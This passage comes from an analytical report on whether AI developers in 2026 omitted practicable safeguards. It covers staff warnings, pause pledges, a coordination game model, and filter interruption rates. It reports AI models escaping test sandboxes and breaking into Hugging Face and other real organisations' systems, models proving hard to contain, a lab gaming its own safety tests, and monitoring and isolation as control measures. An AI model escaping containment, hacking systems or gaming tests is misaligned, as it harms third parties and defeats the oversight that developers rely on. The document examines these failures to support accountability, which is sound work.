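SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides a clearer example. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models had refused all such requests with the classifiers off. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and a week later it received updated versions, including one that refused every such request even with the classifiers off.

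No customer was exposed, because the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. But a jailbreak can get past a classifier, so the model's own refusals are a useful second layer. The episode suggests that restoring this layer took little effort and that testing each layer separately is practicable. A company that tested only the complete system would have missed the weakness. If no developer routinely ran such tests, the whole industry would fall short, but OpenAI let SecureBio run one here.

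Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is the most promising candidate for a measure that nobody fully uses, because a jailbreak cannot extract what the model never learned. In 2025 AISI saw early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but it was unclear how precise or effective this would be in practice. In October 2026 AISI reported that the method was effective and selective for downloadable protein models, though further training might undo it.

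That last drawback matters less for a model on a company's own servers, where the company decides who may retrain it. But general-purpose models are trained on far more varied material, and one with much less knowledge of biology would be less useful to medicine. If researchers show that the method works on such models with a tolerable loss of ability, and every developer still declines to use it, critics will have a much stronger case than they do now.

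## Weighing warnings from company staff

Outsiders can attack a model, but only some employees can attend the meeting where its developer decides to release it. Those employees may know that a colleague proposed a safeguard, what it would have cost and why a manager rejected it. The test of reasonable practicability depends on such facts, but most public warnings from staff are about how dangerous the technology is.

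### Warnings up to the summer of 2026

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a study that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and passed on some employees' concerns without naming them or their companies. One employee thought their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another doubted that their lab could contain a system with human-level abilities, which the lab expected to build fairly soon. Someone with direct knowledge of one lab's practices said it was gaming its safety tests by adjusting a model to pass questions known in advance. The four companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

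Most of the critics who gave their names in this period came from OpenAI. Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as the blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *I Agree With Jacob*. That June, former OpenAI staff published an open letter accusing AI companies of stifling criticism and retaliating against people who raised concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. In January 2025 Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI and called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*.

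Several people left AI companies within days of each other in February 2026. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* mentions an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry and an OpenAI researcher who cited ethical concerns. Tech Brew (2026) described the exit of an OpenAI employee who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and questioned its safeguards against child exploitation. Unusually, her complaint concerned a particular product and a particular safeguard.

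In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies (as counted by Willison, 2026), the largest group to speak out, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement did not accuse any company of leaving out a safeguard.

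### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the main training of new models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In posts that reached more than 100 million people, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but kept racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be part of the remedy.

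Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, not fake.

Two of his senior colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models reliably act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers can nudge models towards better behaviour but have "nothing that can robustly align them". He blamed commercial incentives and the belief that there is a race with less responsible developers, and said many staff desperately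 want to slow down.

Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment. Amodei then said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo notes, they agreed about the danger but not the remedy, because Amodei's plan for pacing development does not involve halting training.

The day after he resigned, Coxon gave Axios an interview that matters more here than his posts. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. So the person who made the most widely read accusation against the industry did not claim to have seen Anthropic omit a safeguard because of the race. He does not seem to have offered the same assurance about OpenAI,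 where he worked for much longer.

### Robinson and the anonymous sources

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 got less attention but is better evidence of what is practicable. He had led the safety team's transparency work and, by his account, the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing products and fixing them after problems appear "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems do.

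Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. He proposes "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a release, so that no single human mistake can cause a disaster (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He wrote that AI companies do not know how to work this way, but other people do. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

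In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain in tests. The report drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. According to these sources, researchers had found no technical solution. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

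OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Its spokesperson said the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

### How much weight to give them

A warning from company staff tends to be more credible if the speaker saw the events firsthand and lost something by speaking out. It also helps if they gave their name, because others can then check where they worked and what they stand to gain. The claim carries more weight if it is specific enough to be proved wrong and has been confirmed by someone who did not get it from the same source.

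| | Coxon, September 2026 | Mills' sources, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct knowledge | How both companies train models; a few months at Anthropic, and no safety role | The internal debates, and for some of them the unreleased models |
| Named | Yes | No |
| Against interest | Left two months before his Anthropic shares vested; still holds OpenAI equity | Unknown, though they presumably risk their jobs |
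| Specific | On motives, but not on any missing safeguard | On how models evade control, but not on any missing safeguard |
| Corroborated | By Hubinger and Marks on the danger | By one another, and partly by public statements from company leaders |

Coxon is a good witness to what people at the two companies believe, but a weaker one on how Anthropic runs its safeguards. He told Axios he had been there four months, while paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, which would mean about ten weeks at most.

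The anonymous sources know more about the newest models, and there are enough of them that the warnings don't depend on one disgruntled employee. But two dozen people from two companies may have attended the same meetings and read the same internal messages, so their accounts can't be counted as two dozen independent observations. Readers also can't tell how many of them work on safety and how many only heard about the tests from colleagues.

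The other difficulty is selection bias. Employees who think their company is careful enough don't resign over it, and no newspaper would report it if they said so. If a company has 4,000 employees and 1% of them would consider any AI developer reckless, however careful, it could lose 40 people in protest while doing everything practicable. In February 2026, Axios added the caveat that most people at these companies remained confident they could steer the technology without great damage. The 1,324 signatures are harder to dismiss as the work of a few malcontents, but nobody has published how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign.

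Differences in hiring also make the number of warnings from each company's staff a poor guide to which company is the most careless. Anthropic's job interviews include a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A developer that recruits people who worry about AI will have worried staff whatever its safeguards are like.

Some worried people keep quiet, so selection also works in the other direction. Jeremie Harris, who runs Gladstone, told Perrigo that many of the people who confided in his team expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they complained publicly. Silence from a company's staff is therefore not good evidence that they are content.

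### Danger, omission and ignorance

Even honest and well-informed staff may be warning about something other than practicability. "This technology may kill us" is testimony about risk, while "we could have done this and did not" is testimony that a safeguard was practicable. "Nobody knows how to control these models" is about the limits of knowledge, and it tends to support the companies on technical safeguards, since a safeguard that nobody knows how to build is not practicable.

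| Statement | Speaker | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone within years | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks | Risk |
| There is no plan for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | Limits of knowledge |
| No method robustly aligns today's models | Marks | Limits of knowledge |
| No technical solution controls the most advanced models | Mills' sources | Limits of knowledge |
| Executives will choose profits over safety | Mills' sources | A prediction, so not yet an omission |
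| A lab games its own safety tests | Anonymous, 2024 | Practicability |
| OpenAI lacks the redundancy and slow planning of a nuclear plant | Robinson | Practicability |

The formula for when a developer may leave out a measure, C > D × (p₀ − p₁) × H, shows why this matters. Coxon's warning, if it is right, means that the harm H is enormous and that its present chance p₀ is not small. That makes it much harder to plead cost against any measure that works. But Coxon does not identify such a measure, so there is no p₁ to put in. (How far anyone should trust a figure like Hubinger's 10% is a separate problem.)

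Hubinger and Marks come close to saying that, for the worst outcomes, no known technical safeguard would make p₁ much lower than p₀. If so, the right-hand side is close to zero for each of those safeguards, and a developer does not fail the test by leaving one out. On technical safeguards, their statements are therefore closer to a defence, though critics often quote them as confessions of negligence. The remaining options are to delay a model, restrict it or not train it. Whether these are practicable depends mainly on cost and competition.

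This defence covers only problems that nobody can solve. Huamani (2026) recounts in *'Gambling with our lives'* that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. OpenAI's models attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Isolating a test computer from the internet, even if a capable model makes it harder, is much closer to ordinary security work than to an unsolved research problem such as preventing a superintelligent system from deceiving its makers.

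Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and other guardrails. These additions suggest that more was practicable before the incidents, if the companies could have foreseen the risk. The 2024 interviews are some evidence that they could have, because someone at a leading lab had already complained about weak containment. It is not known which lab that was, or whether the new measures would have stopped the break-outs. Still, the staff's complaints come closer to supporting a finding against both companies on containment than on any other issue.

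Robinson's comparison also points to measures that already exist, but it is rather general. A nuclear plant has a fixed design and well-understood ways to fail, while a new model may surprise its makers, so much of the nuclear industry's planning may not transfer, though some of it plainly could. For example, requiring a second team to check the isolation before any test of a model's hacking skills would take some time but no new science. Robinson's warning would be stronger evidence if he had named a step like this that OpenAI considered and rejected. OpenAI's list of improvements shows that it could do more than it had been doing, but improving safeguards is not an admission of negligence.

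Of the 2024 complaints, the one about gaming safety tests bears most clearly on practicability, because any lab could stop doing it. But it comes from one anonymous person and concerns one unnamed lab, so it shows at most that some firms fall short. The best-known claim from the interviews, about security, is more mixed evidence. Gladstone reported that many technical staff privately believed many labs could not resist a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker to steal their secrets. It added that such attempts would probably succeed unless the US government helped the labs directly. If the companies needed that help, none of them could have closed the whole gap alone.

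### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Some critics think that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours incumbents, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports. The timing of Coxon's posts encouraged this suspicion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that many people saw Hubinger's post, which appeared weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, as either a public relations blunder or calculated fear marketing. The Wall Street Journal also published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared. This shows that he planned the publicity, but anyone who leaves a job with a message to share might do the same.

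Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and his actions support him. He gave up shares that would soon have been worth a lot, said he was leaving the industry and criticised his former employer as well, although he still owned part of it. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere but no evidence that he was right, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so the same reply does not work for them. However, a company trying to advertise its product would be unlikely to announce that it has no plan for controlling the next one. Hubinger's estimate also had precedents. Axios points out that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Amodei had put the chance of things going very badly at 25% a year earlier.

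The charge about regulation is more plausible for executives than for researchers, because a large company can afford licences and audits that might put a small rival out of business. Readers can reasonably discount what a chief executive says about the need for rules. But motive matters much less when a claim is specific enough to check. Whatever Robinson hoped to achieve by resigning, anyone with access to OpenAI's test systems could check whether a second team reviews how those systems are isolated.

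### Staff at other companies

Nearly all of this testimony concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, so even if it were all true, it would not show that xAI, Meta or Google DeepMind had left out a practicable safeguard.

Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who says he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety in developing its Grok chatbot. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leadership. Kim stands to gain if he wins, but he has given his name and a date, and a court can demand documents from both sides.

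Former xAI employees anonymously made a broader accusation. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Elon Musk, who runs it, regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk replied that safety is everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). Taken literally, the accusation is false, because xAI had published a safety framework and its models refuse many dangerous requests. A milder version fits other evidence, such as FAR.AI's finding that Grok was the cheapest of four leading models to break. Together with Kim's allegations, it moderately supports the claim that xAI does less than its peers.

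There are few warnings from Google DeepMind and Meta staff beyond the signatures of senior people at both companies on *Pacing the Frontier*. Zeteo lists Andreas Kirsch, a Google DeepMind scientist, among the AI researchers who spoke up in the days after Coxon's resignation. Kirsch wondered whether his post would get him into more trouble. Gladstone also interviewed staff of both companies in 2024 but attributed no complaint to either company.

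OpenAI's staff have reasons for caution too. Shortly before Robinson left, the company reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and Bot Mutiny found no reported link between the dismissals and his resignation. Even so, the dismissals may have made colleagues with a complaint more wary of talking to outsiders.

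Staff at Mistral and the Chinese developers do not seem to have made comparable public warnings. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek do not publish a whistleblowing policy, so an employee who knew the company had rejected a practicable safeguard might have no safe way to say so.

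## Testing the defence that cost and competition rule out more

According to Jacob Coxon, Anthropic's staff kept racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Used as a defence of the companies, this reasoning has two parts. First, safeguards cost money, slow down research and make models less useful. Second, if only one company adopts these safeguards, it loses customers and staff to less careful rivals, who then build the same dangerous models, so the public is no safer.

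Competition affects both sides of the formula for when a developer may leave out a measure, C > D × (p₀ − p₁) × H. It adds lost profit to the cost C, and it shrinks the risk reduction p₀ − p₁, because a rival may cause the harm instead. The second effect is the stronger part of the defence. A rich company can hardly argue that a measure is too expensive when H is thousands of deaths, but if the measure would barely change the chance of those deaths, even a modest cost may be grossly disproportionate.

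The argument from competition works only for some safeguards. For example, whatever other developers do, a developer that isolates its test computers better reduces the risk that a model will get out and attack a hospital. Postponing a more capable model achieves much less if a rival releases an equivalent the following week.

### The containment failures of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model for internal use only.

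The news led Anthropic to review the records of 141,006 of its own test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Across six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations in total. A misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to escape.

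OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work and added safeguards, as they explain in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), respectively.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, for longer | Hacking tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments, for several weeks |
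| Added | Stronger isolation for code that models write; monitoring of all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools | A program that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person; stronger isolation; rules for outside testers |
| Response to an alarm | Staff should stop the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes | The program ends the task before a person looks at it |

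Anthropic had accepted similar disruption before it knew of the incidents. In the spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month. Anthropic overlooked safety tests in that work, especially those that outside firms ran.

OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it does not give a figure. Both companies still remained among the leading developers. Neither can now call these measures unaffordable, so the remaining dispute is whether they should have taken them before July.

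### Hindsight and the fixes

Whether these quick fixes count against the companies depends on what they could have foreseen. OpenAI has the weaker excuse because it already had the safeguards. It monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It had also left off protections that were included in the version for customers. In a later, similar test with the customer version's setup, a model's tendency to compromise the surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident.

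Developers have good reason to test a model without its usual restrictions, because these hide what it can do. But this does not explain the lack of monitoring, since developers can monitor a test without making the model less capable. OpenAI also had a warning in late May, when one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how far the behaviour went.

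OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This claim is less convincing, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident. It had some excuse for the failure of the isolation itself, since it had tested the barrier and the models got through by using flaws that nobody knew about. A company cannot repair an unknown flaw, but it can add a second layer in case the first one fails.

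Anthropic's incidents were easy to miss. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. Suppose the sample was 1%. (Anthropic does not give the figure.) The chance of including at least one of the six runs would then be

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%.

Even a 10% sample would have missed all six slightly more often than not. But once Anthropic decided to search all the records, it found the three incidents, the earliest from April, within two days, so a full search was evidently not very burdensome. Checking that a supposedly sealed computer has no internet connection requires no special foresight about AI, and Anthropic accepts that doing this before the tests, or monitoring them live, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

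The fairest version of the hindsight objection is that a company cannot know in advance which of many possible failures will happen. Before an accident, it may see 50 equally plausible weak points, and if each takes two weeks to fix, fixing them all takes 100 weeks of work. Afterwards, people ask why it did not spend two weeks on the one that failed. This would be a good reply if the missing measure had been a narrow repair, but monitoring and layered isolation protect against many different failures, so the work they require does not multiply in the same way.

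Both companies' containment probably fell short of what was practicable before July 2026. Neither cost nor competition excuses them, because each company's own tests put other people at risk. This finding doesn't show that they still fall short after the fixes.

### Computing power and interrupted users

The best published figure for the running cost of a safeguard is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. Monitoring uses a smaller share of the company's total computing power. If the monitored work took up 40% of that total, for example, monitoring would take up another 8%. That would still be a large expense for a company of OpenAI's size. But OpenAI now requires the monitoring, so a similar company would need a good reason to call the cost grossly disproportionate.

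The 20% covers monitoring inside the company, and filters on customers' requests may cost more or less. The companies have said more about how often those filters interrupt users than about what they cost. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports Anthropic's figure that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions when it launched in June. Some of those interventions were presumably correct, so mistakes affected a smaller share. But because the figure is an average, particular users, such as biologists, might still run into the filter every day.

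Anthropic reduced that burden within three months. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, updated versions of the models interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users could see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. The number of wrongful refusals at launch is therefore a poor guide to how many a filter must cause in the long run. But the figures do not show whether the filters became more accurate or merely more lenient. Anthropic made the change after customers complained and shortly before it sold shares to the public, so it was under commercial pressure.

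OpenAI made the opposite choice that week. It warned that the safeguards on its new model, Astra, could slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to hacking. For customers who use the model through their own software, a suspicious task would end. OpenAI expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted, but accepted it despite competition.

### What two delays suggest about the price of waiting

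OpenAI had also delayed Astra. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that the model had a "critical" level of hacking ability. It paused work on Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. By 1 September it had confirmed the "critical" rating, which means that Astra, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. It planned to release the model soon, but to give only selected testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

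OpenAI paused training without waiting for its closest rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. The case counts against the claim that no company can slow down first. But the main training pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI might have decided differently if it had expected to lose a year.

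On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work.

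Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may instead have been reacting to rumours over the weekend of a codebreaking breakthrough at the company. One morning's trading cannot show that safety is profitable, but it does count against the idea that markets punish any company that slows down.

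### How the promises to pause changed

Delays of a few weeks do not prove that a company could stop for as long as safety required. Four developers once committed to doing roughly that, but all four have since weakened or removed those commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

| Developer | Before | After | Reason |
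|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, changed April 2025 | No release of a model above "medium risk" | May consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival has released a similar one | The rival's release is itself the condition |
| Anthropic, changed February 2026 | Stop training at a danger threshold unless it could be certain of safety | Delay as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Stopping alone would not help while competitors were "blazing ahead" |
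| Google DeepMind, by July 2026 | Pause if models approached stated danger thresholds | Weaker commitment or none | Its chief executive suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation |
| Meta, by July 2026 | Pause if models approached stated danger thresholds | Weaker commitment or none | None quoted |

The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because they rest on the reviewers' general description rather than the companies' own wording. Fortune (2025) compared OpenAI's old and new rules the day after the change. For Anthropic, Semafor described the old rule and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quoted the new one. According to Firstpost, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop.

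OpenAI's exception makes some sense, since attackers can switch to the rival's model. But a second model gives them another system to exploit, and it remains a danger even if the rival later withdraws the first or improves its safeguards. When OpenAI announced the release of Astra, the first model it had rated critical, it argued that its safeguards were good enough and did not rely on this exception.

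Anthropic's rule removes the competition defence from whichever company is ahead. A developer with a three-month lead can delay for two months and still be first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as the company currently winning the race, so under its own rule Anthropic had some time to spare. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a lead and whether the lead is significant. Even if every developer copied the rule and applied it honestly, the leader would have to wait only until the others caught up, after which no developer would have to wait.

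The companies' withdrawal of their promises mainly shows that they came to expect a real cost from keeping them and were unwilling to bear it alone. It does not show that keeping them was impracticable. But the original promises are also weak evidence that the companies could ever have sustained a long pause, because the promises required little while no model came near the thresholds.

### When each company holds back only if the other does

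Their reluctance can be rational. Suppose two invented developers, Ash and Birch, can each either hold back until better safeguards are ready or race ahead. The first number in each pair is the outcome's value to Ash, and the second is its value to Birch.

| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Ash holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ash races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ash does best by matching what Birch does. If Birch holds back, Ash gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. If Birch races, Ash gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Birch faces the same choice. Both companies would rather hold back together, but they can stay stuck in a race because neither wants to be the only one that stops.

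How much trust does Ash need? Let *q* be the probability, in Ash's view, that Birch will hold back. Holding back is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Holding back is therefore better when

4q > q + 2, or q > 2/3.

Anything that makes Ash more than two-thirds sure of Birch solves the problem. Outside inspectors might be enough.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a harder problem, the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other company does. The example becomes one if the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5. Trust then no longer helps, because Ash would race even if it knew Birch was holding back. Only a penalty, such as a legal one, would change Ash's choice.

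The companies' behaviour doesn't reveal their true payoffs. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Anthropic says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable mechanism for slowing down together. If they mean it, they are in the easier game, where each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back, and they should be willing to do whatever would make their restraint believable to each other.

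### Measures that only work jointly

British safety law tests what one duty holder can do, which leaves a gap where precautions work only if several act together. Suppose two neighbouring mines flood through the same seam, and neither owner can keep the water out on their own. It would be unfair to blame either for not pumping, but fair to blame one who refused to discuss a joint pump or lobbied against a rule requiring one.

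By the same reasoning, the absence of a joint slowdown does not in itself show that any one AI developer has fallen short. It can still count against the industry if the developers could have arranged a slowdown without undue sacrifice. Each company can publish a promise to slow down if its rivals do, let outsiders verify its conduct, and support a law that binds them all. A company that takes these steps remains free to continue if the others refuse.

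The companies have done some of this, mostly since the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown or pause, and OpenAI proposed an international body with the power to slow development. The Next Web pointed out that both were launching models and preparing to sell shares at about the same time, and that calling for coordination requires no sacrifice. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further by committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which it presented as the way to verify any later agreement. Anthropic made the commitment alone, so other leading developers would struggle to call it impracticable for them.

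Developers have also done some work on shared standards. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow common rules on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI is working with others in the industry on a common way to rate jailbreaks.

An agreement on the pace of AI development is legally riskier, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit what they produce. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. These include Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's reply that his company would not wait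 for one. The lawsuit shows that the legal risk is real, though it does not establish that such an agreement would be illegal.

AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the companies already have more room to work together on safety than the argument over a waiver suggests. If he is right, antitrust law does not explain all of their failures to act jointly.

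Developers may not need a direct agreement. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, sets out four ways to get developers to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. They can pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, sign up with a single auditor, or obey a law. An agreement among themselves is the most obviously exposed to a competition lawsuit. A law avoids that difficulty and also works in a prisoner's dilemma, but the companies cannot pass one.

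Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI companies could have had such a law by now. He told Axios that they had stalled meaningful regulation for years and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". If he is right, the defence is much weaker, since a company should not escape blame by pointing to a race that it helped to keep unregulated. But the charge does not fit every company equally. Amodei says that Anthropic has long argued for regulation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law on independent audits. Judging how much responsibility each company bears for the race would require its lobbying record on each bill.

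Anthropic has come close to quantifying the difference between acting alone and acting together. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. According to Nolan, Anthropic will try a 14-day version alone. The company seems to think it can bear roughly a sixth to a quarter of the delay it wants for everyone. Fourteen days may understate what it could manage alone, but the figure is concrete, and a rival that will not wait that long should have to explain why.

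### Can the test require a delay?

Some people would object that waiting is not a safeguard at all, because a month's delay changes nothing if the company then releases the same model with the same filters. Amodei makes a similar point about the 2023 calls for a pause. He thinks researchers could have done little with the extra time because the models were too weak to teach them much about controlling stronger ones, but he believes an extra year or two would be very useful now.

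Keeping a model private protects against misuse by customers, but it may also leave much of the danger in place, because it does little about theft or a model that acts on its own inside the company. The model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident was never meant for the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic had no plans in August to release a model it called Model 2, but that its staff used the model "heavily".

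A delay can harm others besides the developer. Patients may have to wait longer for a treatment that a better model would have helped find, and Amodei also worries that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. These are serious harms of a long or indefinite halt, but it is harder to see how they could outweigh the benefit of spending six weeks on protecting a dangerous model from theft.

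On the other side, nearly every safeguard takes time, and a developer that may never delay can use only those that are already available. If isolating a test properly takes three weeks, that time is part of what isolation requires. Regulators would make a mine owner wait for props to arrive before sending people underground, even though waiting is not itself a safeguard. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made much the same point when she welcomed OpenAI's pause, arguing that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes, instead of a fixed delay.

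So the test can require a company to wait until it has finished a particular measure, if the measure is worth the wait. It is much less suited to requiring a company to wait until somebody discovers how to control superintelligence, because nobody knows how long that would take or whether anyone would succeed. Several of the employees who have spoken out want a halt of that kind, which is closer to the bans that HSE treats as a separate decision.

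Anthropic's delay is limited, and the company says it may extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wants a law that would block the training or release of models above certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A company that asks for such a law accepts that delay can be a safeguard, although it can still object to waiting alone.

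## Testing the objection that the risks are too uncertain

A developer may concede that it can afford a safeguard, and that its rivals give it no excuse, but still reply that nobody knows whether the safeguard would prevent anything. Set out in steps, the reply goes like this:

1. To find that a developer fell short, a critic has to compare the cost of a safeguard with the risk it removes.
2. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.
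3. Nobody can reliably estimate how far a particular safeguard would lower that probability.
4. Therefore nobody can find that a developer fell short.

The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true. No developer could then be faulted, however careless, which is a good reason to check the statements closely.

### The case against the probabilities

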